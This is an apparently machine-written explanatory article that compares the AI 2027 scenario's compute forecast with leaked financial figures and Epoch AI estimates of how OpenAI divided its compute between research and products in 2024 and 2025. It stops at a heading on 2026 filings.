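# How frontier AI companies split computing power between research and products: the public evidence

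## What AI companies use compute for, and what AI 2027 assumed in April 2025

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, depend on very large numbers of specialised chips, whose capacity the industry calls compute. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use compute both to develop new models and to run finished ones for customers. How a company divides compute between research and products affects how fast its research moves and how much money it has for more chips. No frontier company publishes a full account of this split, so outsiders piece it together from estimates, leaked financial figures, executives' remarks and the documents companies file before selling shares to the public.

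In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) describes how a leading company would divide its compute from 2024 to 2027. By the last quarter of 2027, the company would use 83% of its compute to develop AI and 13% to serve customers.

Figures for compute measure money spent, chips in use or arithmetic operations performed. To add up chips of different makes, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that an activity's share of spending can differ from its share of operations. Experiments leave chips idle between runs, after failed jobs and during debugging, so a dollar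 of research compute tends to buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on a large training run.

### The uses of compute

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and inference runs the trained model to produce output. Denain and Wu consider the popular division of chip use into these two categories too simple on the research side. The final training run, which directly produces a released model, comes after a long exploration. During that exploration, researchers run experiments, which are smaller or exploratory runs that test ideas and produce nothing for release. They also train some models that the company never releases.

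Another large use is synthetic data generation, in which a company runs existing models to produce text or solutions and trains new models on the results. According to Dean, OpenAI probably did this in 2024 by having a model search for answers to a problem, grading them, and training reasoning models such as o1 on the good ones. A newer use is research automation, in which AI systems do the company's research and engineering. All these uses make up R&D compute. Product compute is the inference that serves outside customers, which Dean calls external deployment.

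Automating research and generating synthetic data both use inference, but their purpose is R&D. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, similarly distinguishes inference that improves a model's performance for outside users from inference that is part of a training programme inside the lab. A report that a company uses half its compute for inference is therefore not enough to work out how much goes to products.

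### Why the division matters

A chip being used to serve customers cannot run an experiment at the same time. This may slow research considerably, because compute for experiments, rather than the supply of researchers, limits AI labs' work, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* The magazine quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the Gemini programme would move perhaps five times faster with ten times more compute.

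It is less clear how freely companies move chips between research and deployment. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that more compute for research leaves less for deployment, and wondered whether labs run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader objected in the comments that each research team gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to use nearly all of it. The reader cites no evidence, but even if the reader is right, companies still face the trade-off when managers set the budgets, rather than hour by hour.

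Revenue from products also pays for research. Dean expects growth in the supply of chips to follow demand from AI developers whose annual revenues reach tens of billions of dollars. A company that took computing power away from its products to speed up this year's research would have less to spend on chips next year, unless investors made up the difference. OpenAI needed investors' money in 2024, when by Dean's figures it earned around $4 billion and spent $5.4 billion on compute alone.

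### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean models a single leading company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain, and takes OpenAI in 2024 as the starting point. The company uses an average of 250,000 H100e in 2024, 1 million in 2025, 4 million in 2026 and 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. It divides them as follows:

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
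| Synthetic data generation | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Research automation | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| **R&D total (sum of the rows above)** | **65%** | **68%** | **70%** | **83%** |
| External deployment | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Monitoring means using a cheaper model to check what the company's other models read and write. It covers both customer and internal use, so I exclude it from the R&D total here. The last column shows the scenario's "racing" ending.

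AI 2027 assumes that the split changes little before 2027, with R&D gaining five percentage points from products between 2024 and 2026. The larger shift comes in the first quarter of 2027, when external deployment drops to 20% of compute and experiments jump to 14%.

In the forecast, only 6% of compute runs the AI researchers themselves, even at the end of 2027. Most of the rest goes to synthetic data, training runs for the next models, and experiments to test the AI researchers' ideas. Dean argues that automation makes research labour abundant, so compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Running more AI researchers would leave fewer chips for their experiments. The 6% is still about 1 million H100e, which Dean calculates is enough to run 600,000 copies of a model, each producing 430 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second.

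In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute in June 2027 to run 250,000 AI researchers and 25% for experiments, and compute still limits overall progress. By September, 300,000 copies of a better model think about 50 times faster than humans, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because the company lacks the compute to test more of their ideas.

Dean gives separate reasons for the other rows. Training runs lose share because the company starts no large pre-training runs in 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The company keeps post-training its big 2026 model, mainly by setting it tasks and reinforcing successful attempts. Synthetic data keeps its share because that post-training uses it. External deployment shrinks because internal work takes priority and because the company delays releasing its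 best models while they speed up its own research.

Dean expects product compute to grow from 75,000 H100s in 2024 to about 2 million H100e in late 2027, even as its share of the total falls. The word "inference" can mislead because it covers more than serving customers. In the late-2027 column, synthetic data, research automation, external deployment and monitoring are all inference. Together they use 45% of compute, but only 13% of compute goes to customers.

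### How firm the forecast is

The 2024 column is based on rough cross-checks. For products, Dean starts from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement in February 2024 that the company generated 100 billion words a day. Dean scales this up for growth in use and for the long outputs of reasoning models, then adds an equal amount of input. The result is about 2 trillion tokens a day, roughly what 75,000 H100s could process at 10% utilisation. Altman's figure is a solid starting point, but Dean's multipliers are guesses. For research automation, Dean calculates that the assumed compute would give each of 1,000 employees about 16 minutes of model output a day.

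The training row is less well supported. Dean supports it with one pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. Those workloads total 650,000 chip-months, just over half of the row's 1.2 million (40% of 250,000 chips for a year). The row is also not an estimate of final training runs, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks compute, estimates took only a small part of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024. The R&D total is safer to compare with later evidence than the split between training runs and experiments.

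Dean labels this part of the supplement exploratory and uncertain, "a best guess not an informed forecast". The sections on how many chips the world will make and who will use them carry a stronger label, "uncertain but informed". AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026. After that, AI begins to speed up AI research in the scenario, and the AI Futures Project finds it plausible that events could run up to about five times slower or faster than described. The jump in R&D from 70% to 83% falls entirely in that less certain period, and Dean's main reason for it holds only if AI systems have taken over much of the research by then.

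So far, AI 2027's figures for total compute and revenue have held up better than its assumed split of compute. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) rates compute growth as mostly on pace and OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, as slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. But according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 compute went in roughly equal parts to R&D and to inference for its products, whereas Dean had assumed 68% for R&D and 30% for inference.

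### The margin that the forecast implies

Companies rarely disclose product compute, but it follows from three figures that leak or appear in filings more often. Let R be a company's revenue, C its total compute cost over the same period, and S the cost of the compute that serves customers. The serving margin m is the part of revenue left after paying S, as a share of revenue:

m = (R − S) / R, and therefore S = (1 − m) × R.

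Dividing S by the total compute cost gives

**product share = (1 − m) × R / C.**

A company with $10 billion of revenue, a serving margin of 60% and $8 billion of compute costs spends $4 billion on serving customers, so its product share is 50%. If the margin were 80%, the product share would be 25%.

The formula gives a share of spending, which matches the share of chips only if chips for customers and chips for research cost the same. The margin must also include the cost of serving free users, because leaving it out makes the product share too low. Anthropic's revenue and compute cost for the first half of 2026 are now public, at $16.286 billion and $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The part that served customers is still an estimate, which *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes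 to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports as less than a third.

Dean's figures can also be used to calculate the margin from the product share, rather than the reverse. For 2027, Dean puts compute spending at $20 billion, $25 billion, $30 billion and $45 billion in successive quarters, with product shares of 20%, 19%, 18% and 13%. Serving customers then costs $4.0 billion, $4.75 billion, $5.4 billion and $5.85 billion, or $20 billion over the year. The table also shows earlier years. Its margins are calculated from Dean's numbers and are not Dean's own projections.

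| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Compute spending | $5.4B | $12.5B | $30B | $120B |
| Product share | 33% | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.8B | $3.8B | $8.4B | $20B |
| Implied serving margin | 55% | 73% | 81% | 86% |

The supplement's section on finances has a second set of compute costs for 2024 to 2027: $6 billion, $16 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion. These differ from the amounts above in every year, and by $20 billion in 2027. With these costs and the same product shares, the implied margin rises from about 50% in 2024 to about 88% in 2027, a similar amount to the rise under the first set.

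The 2024 margin is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates a margin of about 50% for OpenAI that year from reported figures. The 2027 forecast depends on the margin rising after that. In Dean's figures, revenue per dollar of compute spending grows from 74 cents in 2024 to $1.17 in 2027, which would increase the product share of compute if the margin stayed constant. At the 2024 margin, serving $140 billion of revenue in 2027 would cost about $62 billion, or 52% of the company's compute. To reach 17% instead, the company has to cut the compute behind each dollar of revenue from 45 cents to 14.

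Several of Dean's other assumptions would help with that: inference chips of the company's own design, smaller models with the same abilities, and corporate customers who pay high prices for AI workers or early access. However, AI 2027 assumed that rivals were three to nine months behind the leader, and the AI Futures Project found in early 2026 that the top US companies were at most about two months apart. With rivals that close, a company would probably find it harder to charge so much more than its serving costs or to withhold its best models from customers.

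## OpenAI in 2024: most compute went to research, little of it to final training runs

In September 2024, reporters at The Information and The New York Times saw leaked financial documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. Epoch AI estimates from their reports that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on R&D. Only about $0.5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The company owned few AI chips at the time and rented its capacity from cloud companies, so its cloud costs cover nearly all the compute it used.

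### From the leaked figures to $5 billion of R&D

The reports gave three amounts for 2024: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion could represent a larger sum spent in 2024. The reports did not give the number of years. Epoch AI assumed two, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion. R&D, meaning training and research together, then comes to $5 billion, or 74% of the $6.8 billion total.

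Doubling the $1 billion charge assumes that all of it was for work done in 2024. If OpenAI had also spread the cost of its 2023 research compute over two years, part of the charge would be for that earlier research. For example, if research compute had cost $0.5 billion in 2023, the 2024 amount would be $1.5 billion and the R&D share would be 71%.

Other figures in the documents make the total plausible. *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* (Isaac and Griffith, 2024) reported expected revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of roughly $5 billion, which implies costs of about $8.7 billion. Compute makes up 67% of that if research compute is counted at $1 billion, as in the accounts. This share fits The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, which summarises The Information's report and says training and running models takes 60–80%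 of OpenAI's spending. Because these checks use the same documents as the total, they test whether the figures are consistent, not whether they are accurate.

### What the final training runs cost

OpenAI does not publish the cost of its training runs, so Epoch AI estimated the cost for models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. This window is one quarter later than the 2024 calendar year because companies pay for training some months before a release.

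The largest of these models was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips OpenAI used for it than about the number of operations, so it calculated the cost directly:

cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour.

It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, with each range spanning the 10th to 90th percentiles. The cluster size comes from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from an outside estimate. The run probably lasted from May to September. The geometric midpoints are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of about $390 million. The run would cost $130 million if all three inputs were at the low end and $1.19 billion if all were at the high end.

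For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations used in training and converted that into chip-hours. It estimated 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4o. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If it achieves 30% of that and costs $2 an hour, training GPT-4o cost between $19 million and $93 million. The estimate for the video model Sora Turbo has a much wider range, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. For reasoning models such as o1, Epoch AI counted only the training added to an existing base model, which it estimated at 1% to 30% of the base model's compute.

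The final runs cost about $0.5 billion in total, or roughly 10% of R&D compute and 7% of all compute. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of this, so the estimate depends heavily on one model. The final runs would still have to cost five times as much to reach half of R&D spending. At the highest estimate of its cost, GPT-4.5 would take 24% of R&D spending.

### How the R&D share changes with the assumptions

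The split between research and products depends moderately on the amortization period and more on whose inference is counted. Microsoft licensed OpenAI's models and ran them for its own products, such as Copilot and the Azure service for developers. The leaked $1.8 billion presumably excludes this inference. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's cost was significant but may have been smaller than OpenAI's own, because OpenAI's products reportedly earned more. Adding another $1.8 billion for Microsoft therefore gives a high estimate of total inference spending.

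| Assumption | R&D compute | Product compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research amortized over one year | $4.0B | $1.8B | 69% |
| Over two years (Epoch AI's assumption) | $5.0B | $1.8B | 74% |
| Over three years | $6.0B | $1.8B | 77% |
| Over two years, with Microsoft's inference added | $5.0B | $3.6B | 58% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) supports a similar upper limit. It puts the compute behind Microsoft's OpenAI products at up to about 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet, which would be worth $1.7 billion in 2024. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from these products, but it did not pay for the chips and may have been unable to move them to research. Microsoft's inference is therefore better left out when estimating how OpenAI divided the compute it controlled.

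### What later leaks changed

The table's $1.8 billion for inference is uncertain. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position*, an account of the 2024 documents, gives $2 billion, which would lower the R&D share to 71%. In 2025, the blogger Ed Zitron reported from other documents, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, that OpenAI's inference on Microsoft's Azure cloud cost $3.77 billion in 2024. If R&D compute was still $5 billion, its share would be 57%. If OpenAI's total compute spending was only $6.8 billion, R&D's share would fall to 45% and products would have used most of the compute.

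Some of this inference probably did not serve customers. Zitron reports, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, that audited accounts leaked in June 2026 put OpenAI's 2024 cost of revenue, meaning what it spent to deliver its products, at $2.65 billion. The Financial Times also reported on the accounts, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*. If both leaks are correct, OpenAI booked at least $1.1 billion of its Azure inference under another heading. Some of that may have paid for synthetic data generation or other internal work, which counts as R&D, or for serving free users, which counts as product compute. Zitron also could not reconcile the Azure figures with earlier reports.

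The audited accounts suggest that $1.8 billion was somewhat too low. The September documents relied on a projection for the last quarter of 2024, which by Zitron's figures accounted for 39% of the year's Azure inference cost. The Decoder reports that the documents put OpenAI's gross margin at 41%, which on $3.7 billion of revenue means a cost of revenue of about $2.2 billion. The audited figure was $2.65 billion, about a fifth higher. Counting all of that as product compute, against $5 billion of R&D compute, gives an R&D share of 65%. This probably overstates product compute, because cost of revenue usually includes more than chips, unless OpenAI booked the cost of many of its free users elsewhere.

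The accounts are less helpful on research compute because their R&D figure of $7.81 billion also includes salaries and every other research cost. That total is consistent with $5 billion of research compute but doesn't confirm it. In September 2026, after both leaks, Epoch AI still held that R&D took a larger share of compute in 2024 than in 2025, when the split was roughly even. An R&D share of about 65% to 74% fits the evidence best, and it falls below half only under the most pessimistic reading of the Azure figures.

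All these shares also depend on how OpenAI recorded its cloud costs. According to The Decoder, Microsoft appeared to offset some of those costs with credits from its investment. The Decoder later cited a TechCrunch report that credits covered much of the cost of training, while OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash. Counting only cash would therefore make research's share look smaller than it was.

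### What the other $4.5 billion paid for

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) summarises the finding as "Most of OpenAI’s 2024 compute went to experiments". This is more specific than the calculation supports, because Epoch AI subtracted the cost of final runs from R&D compute spending and did not measure experiments separately. The remaining $4.5 billion covers everything else, including small tests, trial runs for GPT-4.5, basic research, synthetic data, failed runs, and models that OpenAI never released or released after March 2025. If Epoch AI extended its window, it would count the final runs for those later models as final runs instead.

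The estimate also doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on fundamental research, meaning speculative work that might take years to produce useful results. The remainder includes both tests of unfamiliar designs and trial runs for the next version of ChatGPT. The 74% is therefore little help in judging whether OpenAI behaves more like a research institute or a product company. This limitation does not affect the comparison with AI 2027, which also counts product-directed model development as R&D.

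The final runs' share of operations was probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave more chips idle. If a dollar spent on the rest of R&D bought half as many operations as a dollar spent on final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of R&D operations instead of 10%. That would still be a small share, but the difference matters when using the estimate to predict the size of training runs.

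### The same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai

The OpenAI estimate covers only one year, which may have been unusual, for example because many projects were abandoned. In March 2026, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January. Both had to disclose their R&D compute spending in their listing documents, so that figure is more reliable than the one for OpenAI.

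| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | H2 2024 to H1 2025 |
| Models released | Q2 2024 to Q1 2025 | 2025 | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs as share of R&D compute | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu estimated how many operations it took to produce each released model. They divided that number by the operations a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by the price of a chip-hour to get the cost. They assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, at $1.50 to $3 an hour. For pre-training, they assumed that the chips ran at 15% to 35% of their peak speed. They then ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values from these ranges to see how much the results could vary.

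The MiniMax figure depends a good deal on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% (90% interval of 6% to 24%). This is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research behind Hailuo from the R&D total. Z.ai's true share may be below 12.3%, because its disclosed figure includes fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of its own hardware.

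Companies behind the frontier might spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy what already works for others. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion. Their results still make it less likely that OpenAI's 10% was peculiar to 2024. However, the three estimates share a method, so a mistake in the assumed prices or chip speeds could affect them all. They also cover only the split within R&D, not how much compute MiniMax or Z.ai used for customers.

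### How AI 2027's figures for 2024 compare

The AI 2027 forecast starts from OpenAI in 2024, so this comparison is the most direct test of its assumptions. The table converts Dean's percentages into dollars and lists them beside the leaked amounts, with research amortized over two years.

| | AI 2027 for 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | $5.4B | $6.8B |
| Products | 33% ($1.8B) | 26% ($1.8B) |
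| All R&D | 65% ($3.5B) | 74% ($5.0B) |
| Training | 40% ($2.2B) | 44% ($3.0B) |
| Other R&D | 25% ($1.4B) | 29% ($2.0B) |

Dean's split between research and products nearly matches the one from the leaked figures. The dollar amounts for products are the same, although Dean explains the 33% with a count of words and tokens rather than with the leaked inference cost. The shares differ because Dean used a lower total, the $5.4 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing, according to the Times. If OpenAI amortized its research over a single year, the leaked figures give 69% for R&D and 31% for products, which is even closer to Dean's split. The audited cost of revenue implies an R&D share of 65%, which equals Dean's, though this is partly luck because the inputs are so uncertain.

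Dean's forecast has OpenAI using 460,000 H100e by the end of 2024, which is also reasonable. It falls between Epoch AI's two estimates for that date, 384,000 based on the electrical power OpenAI disclosed and 506,000 based on its cloud spending, though both have wide error margins.

Dean and Epoch AI seem to disagree sharply about how compute was divided within R&D. Dean gives training runs 40% of all compute and experiments 4%, while Epoch AI gives final runs 7% and other R&D 66%. Much of the gap comes from how they define the categories. Dean counts attempts to build the next generation of models as training, whether or not OpenAI released the result, and lists synthetic data separately. Epoch AI counts both the unreleased attempts and the synthetic data as other R&D. OpenAI's own figure for "training", 44% of compute, is close to Dean's 40%, but nobody outside the company knows whether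 OpenAI and Dean define training the same way.

Some of the disagreement is probably real. The reinforcement learning that Dean counts as training would cost about $365 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's ranges put the final runs of the reasoning models at a few tens of millions of dollars at most. Trial runs could account for part of the difference, but then much of what Dean calls training was closer to experimentation.

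In the forecast for 2027, experiments grow from 4% of compute to 35%. If trial runs and abandoned models count as experiments, OpenAI may already have been well above 4% in 2024, and part of the predicted rise would only reflect a change in what is counted as an experiment. Dean's starting point for R&D as a whole was about right or slightly low.

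## OpenAI in 2025: product demand rose to about half of compute

OpenAI more than doubled its spending on compute in 2025, and most of the extra money went to serving customers. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that OpenAI split the year's compute roughly equally between R&D and inference for products, whereas R&D had probably taken 65% to 74% in 2024. Spending on R&D compute still rose, but spending on product compute grew much faster.

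The even split comes from press reports, mainly by the technology news outlet The Information, not from a disclosure by OpenAI. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) explains how Epoch AI sorts such reports. Epoch AI counts cloud spending on running models for users as inference, and spending on research, development and training as R&D. These categories match product compute and R&D compute. It rates figures that reporters get from insiders as "likely", and reserves "confident" for official sources with specific numbers.

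### Forecasts and later figures

In mid-2025, OpenAI still expected R&D to take the larger share of its compute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, the company expected to spend over $9 billion on training that year, about $2 billion more than it had budgeted. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also gives about $9 billion, but for all R&D compute.

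Demand then outran the forecast for inference. The Information reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell to 33% in 2025, from 40% the year before, because server costs grew faster than revenue. OpenAI had forecast 46%. Inference cost $8.4 billion instead of the $6.6 billion expected in the summer. R&D compute came to $8.3 billion, according to Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*

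| | Projected in mid-2025 | Reported later |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | about $9B | $8.3B |
| Inference for products | $6.6B | $8.4B |
| Total | $15.6B | $16.7B |
| R&D share | 58% | 50% |

The totals are approximate because they are sums of figures from separate reports. Epoch AI uses a slightly lower total of $16.3 billion for 2025, which would make the R&D share 51%.

Inference costs quadrupled in 2025 to about $8.4 billion, which implies about $2.1 billion in 2024. They rose by about $6.3 billion, while spending on R&D compute rose by $3.3 billion from an estimated $5 billion. Products accounted for roughly two-thirds of the increase in compute spending.

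Some of that increase came from higher prices. The Decoder reports that OpenAI bought more expensive capacity at short notice when demand for ChatGPT and its developer services exceeded expectations. Products' share of chips may therefore have been smaller than their share of spending. If chips for products cost 20% more on average than chips for research, products would account for half of the spending but only about 45% of the chips.

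### Free users and the margin

Sevilla and colleagues, citing The Information, report that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion serving paying users in 2025. Free users therefore accounted for nearly half of inference spending and almost a quarter of all compute.

The product share calculated from a margin depends on whether that margin includes the cost of serving free users. OpenAI tracks a "compute margin", which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after running models for paying users. With revenue of $13.1 billion and a cost of $4.5 billion for paying users, this margin is 66%. Calculating the product share from it would put products at only 27% of compute, about the same as in 2024. Including free users lowers the margin to 36% and raises the product share to 50%.

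The reported gross margin of 33% implies a similar amount for inference, about $8.8 billion, or 51% of compute. Sevilla and colleagues use this amount, having raised their estimate of inference costs in March 2026 after receiving new information. They disclose that Epoch AI has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company reviewed the analysis.

### The audited accounts suggest more R&D

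The audited accounts that leaked in June 2026 are harder to reconcile with an even split. According to Zitron's figures, OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion (62%) of its 2025 payments to Microsoft as R&D, $6.05 billion as cost of revenue and $0.53 billion as sales and marketing. The R&D payments to Microsoft alone exceed the $8.3 billion reported for all R&D compute, even though OpenAI also rented chips from other companies.

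Microsoft computing credits may explain part of the difference. 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the accounts, lists them among OpenAI's non-cash expenses, so, as in 2024, counting only cash may understate R&D. The cost of revenue may also include the 20% of revenue that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, about $2.6 billion in 2025. Without that $2.6 billion, R&D would be 73% of the payments.

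However, OpenAI may have recorded some product compute as R&D. Zitron's earlier leak put OpenAI's inference spending on Microsoft's Azure cloud at about $8.7 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The accounts show only $6.6 billion of payments to Microsoft under cost of revenue and sales for the whole year. If both leaks are right, OpenAI recorded at least $2.1 billion of Azure inference elsewhere, most likely under R&D. If all of that inference served free users, counting it under products would bring the Microsoft payments back to an even split between research and products. But some of it may have been internal work, as in 2024.

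A reasonable estimate of R&D's share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 is 50% to 60%. Epoch AI published its estimate of an even split three months after the accounts leaked, and the reports it relies on separate compute from other costs more clearly than the accounts do.

### How fast the fleet grew

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which Epoch AI converts into H100e.

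| End of year | Power | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million H100e |

Power roughly tripled each year, while compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. Nvidia's GB200, for example, has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100 but needs about 1.4 times the server power. By the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

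The conversion is uncertain because OpenAI rounded its figures and marked the one for 2025 as an estimate. The figures may also include cooling and other overheads, though Epoch AI considers it 90% likely that they cover only computing equipment. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending and the rental price of chips, gives 1.64 million.

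If the fleet grew at a steady rate within each year, these year-end figures imply an average of about 210,000 H100e in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. Splitting those averages according to the spending shares gives research about 160,000 H100e in 2024 and 450,000 in 2025, while products went from about 55,000 to 450,000. Research therefore had nearly three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, even though its share fell by about a third.

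### Shortages and chips moved from research

Despite this growth, OpenAI ran short of chips several times in 2025. When it released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, among ChatGPT users only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan got access at first. Altman wrote on X that the company had grown a lot and was "out of GPUs". He said OpenAI would add tens of thousands more the following week and then open the model to the cheaper Plus plan.

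A larger surge followed in late March, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Two days after the launch, Altman wrote that the company's GPUs were "melting" and announced temporary limits on image generation. He said free users would soon get three images a day. On 1 April he warned that the shortage would delay new releases and sometimes slow the service.

Altman later told Bloomberg that OpenAI had borrowed computing capacity from research to cope with demand for images, and had slowed the release of other features. He said the company did not have hundreds of thousands of idle GPUs. This is the clearest first-hand account of chips moving from research to products.

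OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had too little time and compute for the experiments needed to scale up GPT-5's post-training further, and that competition pushed it to release sooner. Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, but it suggests that research was also short of compute.

Demand rose again after GPT-5 launched, and Altman published an order of priority for the following months. OpenAI would first give paying ChatGPT users more usage than they had before the launch. It would then serve developers who paid to build on its models, up to the capacity already promised to them, then improve the free service, and finally meet new demand from developers. The list ranked only customers, so it does not show whether OpenAI would take chips from research to serve any of them. Altman added that the fleet would roughly double over the next five months.

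OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the podcaster Matthew Berman in an October 2025 interview that Altman and Fidji Simo, who runs the products side, decide how to split compute between research and products. Mark Chen, the head of research, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, then divide the research share among projects. The March episode shows that managers can change these budgets quickly.

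These accounts are good evidence that OpenAI can move chips between research and products, and that a surge in product demand can temporarily take priority over research. None includes how many chips moved or for how long, so the accounts cannot establish the split for a year. OpenAI also handled surges by limiting use and renting more capacity, neither of which reduces the computing power available for research.

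Sevilla and colleagues estimate that Sora 2, OpenAI's very popular video generator, produced about 330 million videos in 2025 and cost roughly $250 million to run. That is about 3% of the company's inference spending for the year. The steady growth of ChatGPT and the developer business probably raised products' share of compute far more than any single launch did.

OpenAI's executives also had a reason to stress the shortage, since they were raising money for more chips. Fortune (2025) relayed a report in September that OpenAI had told investors it might spend $115 billion through 2029, about $80 billion more than it previously expected. Babu and Rooprai of Reuters reported that Altman said the same year that OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing resources. The appeals continued after 2025. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan,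 2026) describes how the company's spending target for 2030 rose within five months.

The shortages were probably real. OpenAI limited usage even though this annoys customers, and it paid extra for capacity at short notice, which helped push its margin 13 points below its own forecast. The executives had an interest in raising money, so they may have exaggerated how severe the shortages were or how much computing power research lost.

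### How AI 2027's figures for 2025 compare

The product share rose sharply, though Dean had expected it to stay roughly the same through 2025. The table uses the later reported figures and the fleet estimates above.

| | AI 2027 for 2025 | Reported or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $14B | $13.1B |
| All compute | $12.5B | $16.7B |
| R&D compute | 68% ($8.5B) | 50% ($8.3B) |
| Product compute | 30% ($3.8B) | 50% ($8.4B) |
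| Average fleet | 1 million H100e | about 900,000 H100e |
| Fleet used for R&D | 680,000 H100e | about 450,000 H100e |

The forecast was 18 percentage points too high on R&D's share but nearly right on R&D spending. It predicted $8.5 billion, which falls between the $8.3 billion reported later and the $9 billion projected during the year. R&D's share was lower than forecast because OpenAI's total spending was about $4 billion higher than Dean assumed, and the extra money went to products.

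The close match depends on which of Dean's two cost projections one uses. The higher one, $16 billion for 2025, is closer to the actual total, but a 68% R&D share of it would be $10.9 billion, about $2.6 billion more than reported.

R&D compute fell well short of the forecast when measured in chips. Dean's figures imply a cost of $12,500 per H100e for the year, but OpenAI seems to have paid around $18,000, so the same R&D budget bought about a third less compute. Even if R&D used 60% of the fleet, as the audited accounts might suggest, it would have had about 540,000 H100e instead of the forecast 680,000.

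OpenAI's revenue was slightly below the forecast, but its product share was larger because it spent more on product compute per dollar of revenue. Dean's figures imply 27 cents of product compute for every dollar of revenue, while OpenAI spent about 64 cents, with 34 going to paying users and 30 to free ones. Dean checked the 2024 product share against all the words OpenAI generated, including those for free users, so the forecast did not simply leave them out. The forecast was based on revenue growing much faster than the cost of serving everyone, but in 2025 the cost grew faster.

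## Filings and forecasts in 2026: Anthropic's accounts and what other companies disclose

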